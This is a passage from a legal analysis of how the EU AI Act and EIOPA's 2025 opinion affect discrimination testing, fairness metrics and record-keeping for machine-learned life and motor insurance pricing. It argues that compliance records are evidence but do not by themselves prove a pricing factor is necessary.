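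The duty to delete can also make it harder for an insurer to prove its justification if a customer sues after the data has been erased. Royal & Sun Alliance lost the *Ross* case partly because it no longer had the figures behind its policy. An insurer should therefore keep anonymous summary figures, such as the average premium and claims cost for each group in each area, along with the calculation. It will probably also need to collect new data when it refits the model, since an update can reintroduce the bias.

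Article 4a permits insurers to use sensitive data, but customers still don't have to provide it. It also expressly creates no duty to look for bias in motor insurance systems and others outside the high-risk category. Some insurers may prefer not to look, because a test could produce evidence against them. That is risky if a claimant can use other data to show a disadvantage, because the insurer then has to justify a gap it has never examined.

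The table compares a life insurer and a motor insurer that each use a machine-learned pricing model.

| | Life insurer | Motor insurer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 unless an older model is exempt | No |
| Checking data for bias | Required of the provider | Expected by insurance supervisors |
| Impact assessment | Required before first use | A proportionate assessment, expected by supervisors |
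| Records | Full technical documentation | Enough to reproduce and trace the model |
| Health data | Usually holds some, but needs a legal basis to reuse them for testing | Usually holds little |
| Data on ethnic origin | Rarely holds any; may collect them under Article 4a | The same |
| Ethnic disadvantage from a neutral factor | Needs an objective justification | Needs an objective justification |

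The life insurer has more duties and often better data on disability, but it has no advantage in testing for ethnic bias because its medical questionnaire does not ask about ethnic origin.

### What EIOPA expects of motor and home insurers

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion gives national supervisors guidance on applying existing insurance law to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk, including most motor and home pricing. It creates no new requirements.

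An insurer should assess how much a system could affect customers and its own business, then choose safeguards to match. Relevant factors include the number of customers, the sensitivity of the data, the risk of discrimination and whether the law makes the cover compulsory. Several of these would apply to a machine-learned motor tariff, so a supervisor could reasonably expect thorough checks.

EIOPA expects insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data, including unlawful proxies, such as location used to infer ethnicity. Insurers should remove a proxy unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and its use is appropriate and necessary. The opinion's most useful contribution is to bring this justification test into everyday supervision, so that a supervisor can ask a motor insurer to justify its postcode factor before any customer has complained.

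However, EIOPA's definition of proxy discrimination may be too narrow, because it refers to characteristics that a model indirectly infers from other information. In the postcode example, the definition clearly covers the €36 of the gap that comes from the proxy effect, but indirect discrimination law also covers the other €30.

Insurers should also monitor results, using fairness metrics where appropriate. The annex lists several, but explains most of them with examples from recruitment, medicine or advertising, where the outcome is yes or no. Insurers need to adapt these metrics to assess prices, which vary by amount. EIOPA warns that some metrics can conflict with charging equal prices for equal risks, and lets each insurer choose those that best suit its business model.

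Insurers should adapt their explanations to the recipient. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a full account of how the system works. Customers who ask should learn in plain language how it influenced a decision that materially affects them. For complex models, insurers may use tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each factor contributed to a particular price, if they document the tool's assumptions and limits. Such a tool might attribute €55 of a premium to the postcode, but it would not show whether the insurer needed to use the postcode.

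The records should make the model reproducible and traceable. For higher-risk uses, the annex suggests recording why the insurer chose its type of algorithm, which trade-offs it made and how it checked for bias. For high-impact systems, the annex also suggests recording the training data, the settings and the random starting values used in training. These are an expert group's illustrations, and insurers can choose other ways to make a model auditable.

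An insurer remains responsible for a model that it buys. If the vendor's trade secrets prevent a full check, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits or extra testing. A supervisor is therefore unlikely to accept a motor insurer's explanation that only the vendor knows why prices are higher in minority districts. In 2027, two years after the opinion's publication, EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors apply it, and may issue more detailed guidance.

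### Does compliance help to prove necessity?

The best argument that compliance helps an insurer justify its pricing is that it produces reliable evidence, which the companies in *CHEZ* and *Ross* lacked. An insurer that follows the AI Act or EIOPA's suggestions will have its data, reasons and test results on file. If it recorded why it rejected a model with a smaller gap between ethnic groups, a court can judge whether the reason was good. The same records help claimants and equality bodies if they show that the insurer knew of a less discriminatory model and ignored it.

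Compliance also costs money, and insurers may cite this as a reason for not testing. Xenidis argues that using AI lawfully may be expensive and that promises of large savings deserve scepticism. This argument fits the case law on justification, under which a company cannot defend discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more.

However, an insurer can meet all these requirements without asking whether it needs the disputed factor. The AI Act lets providers of insurance pricing systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. If they follow the EU's harmonised standards, authorities will presume that they comply with the requirements of the Act that those standards cover, but not that they comply with the equality directives.

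Choosing a convenient metric can make the problem worse. EIOPA's list of metrics includes individual fairness, under which similar people should be treated similarly. The tariff in the postcode example passes this test if "similar" means having the same rating factors, because everyone in a postcode pays the same price. Yet the €66 gap between the groups remains. An insurer could truthfully report that its model passed a recognised fairness test, and a court could still find that the model discriminated.

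Kristof Meding's *It's complicated* (2025), a paper on how the AI Act relates to non-discrimination law and technical fairness methods, explains part of this mismatch. Meding finds that most of the Act's non-discrimination rules apply only to high-risk systems. Those rules cover both a system's input data and the monitoring of its outputs, but they are often inconsistent, and it is unclear whether developers can carry out some of the required checks. He recommends more specific auditing and testing methods.

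Insurance illustrates his point because Article 10 focuses on the data, while indirect discrimination depends on the effect of the price. The claims data in the postcode example could be complete, accurate and representative and still produce the €66 gap, and better data would only make the measurement of that gap more precise.

A court should therefore treat compliance as a source of evidence and look at what the records contain. A life insurer's file might show that its model is accurate, that it satisfied two fairness metrics and that an actuary approved it. This proves that the insurer took care, but it is little evidence that the tariff is necessary. The file would be much more persuasive if it also compared the tariff with one that halved the postcode effect, and used past price changes to estimate how many customers the insurer would lose by switching.

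Breaking the rules does not prove discrimination either, since an insurer with poor records may still have a lawful tariff. But the insurer has to prove its justification, and a court has little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt about tests it should have run.
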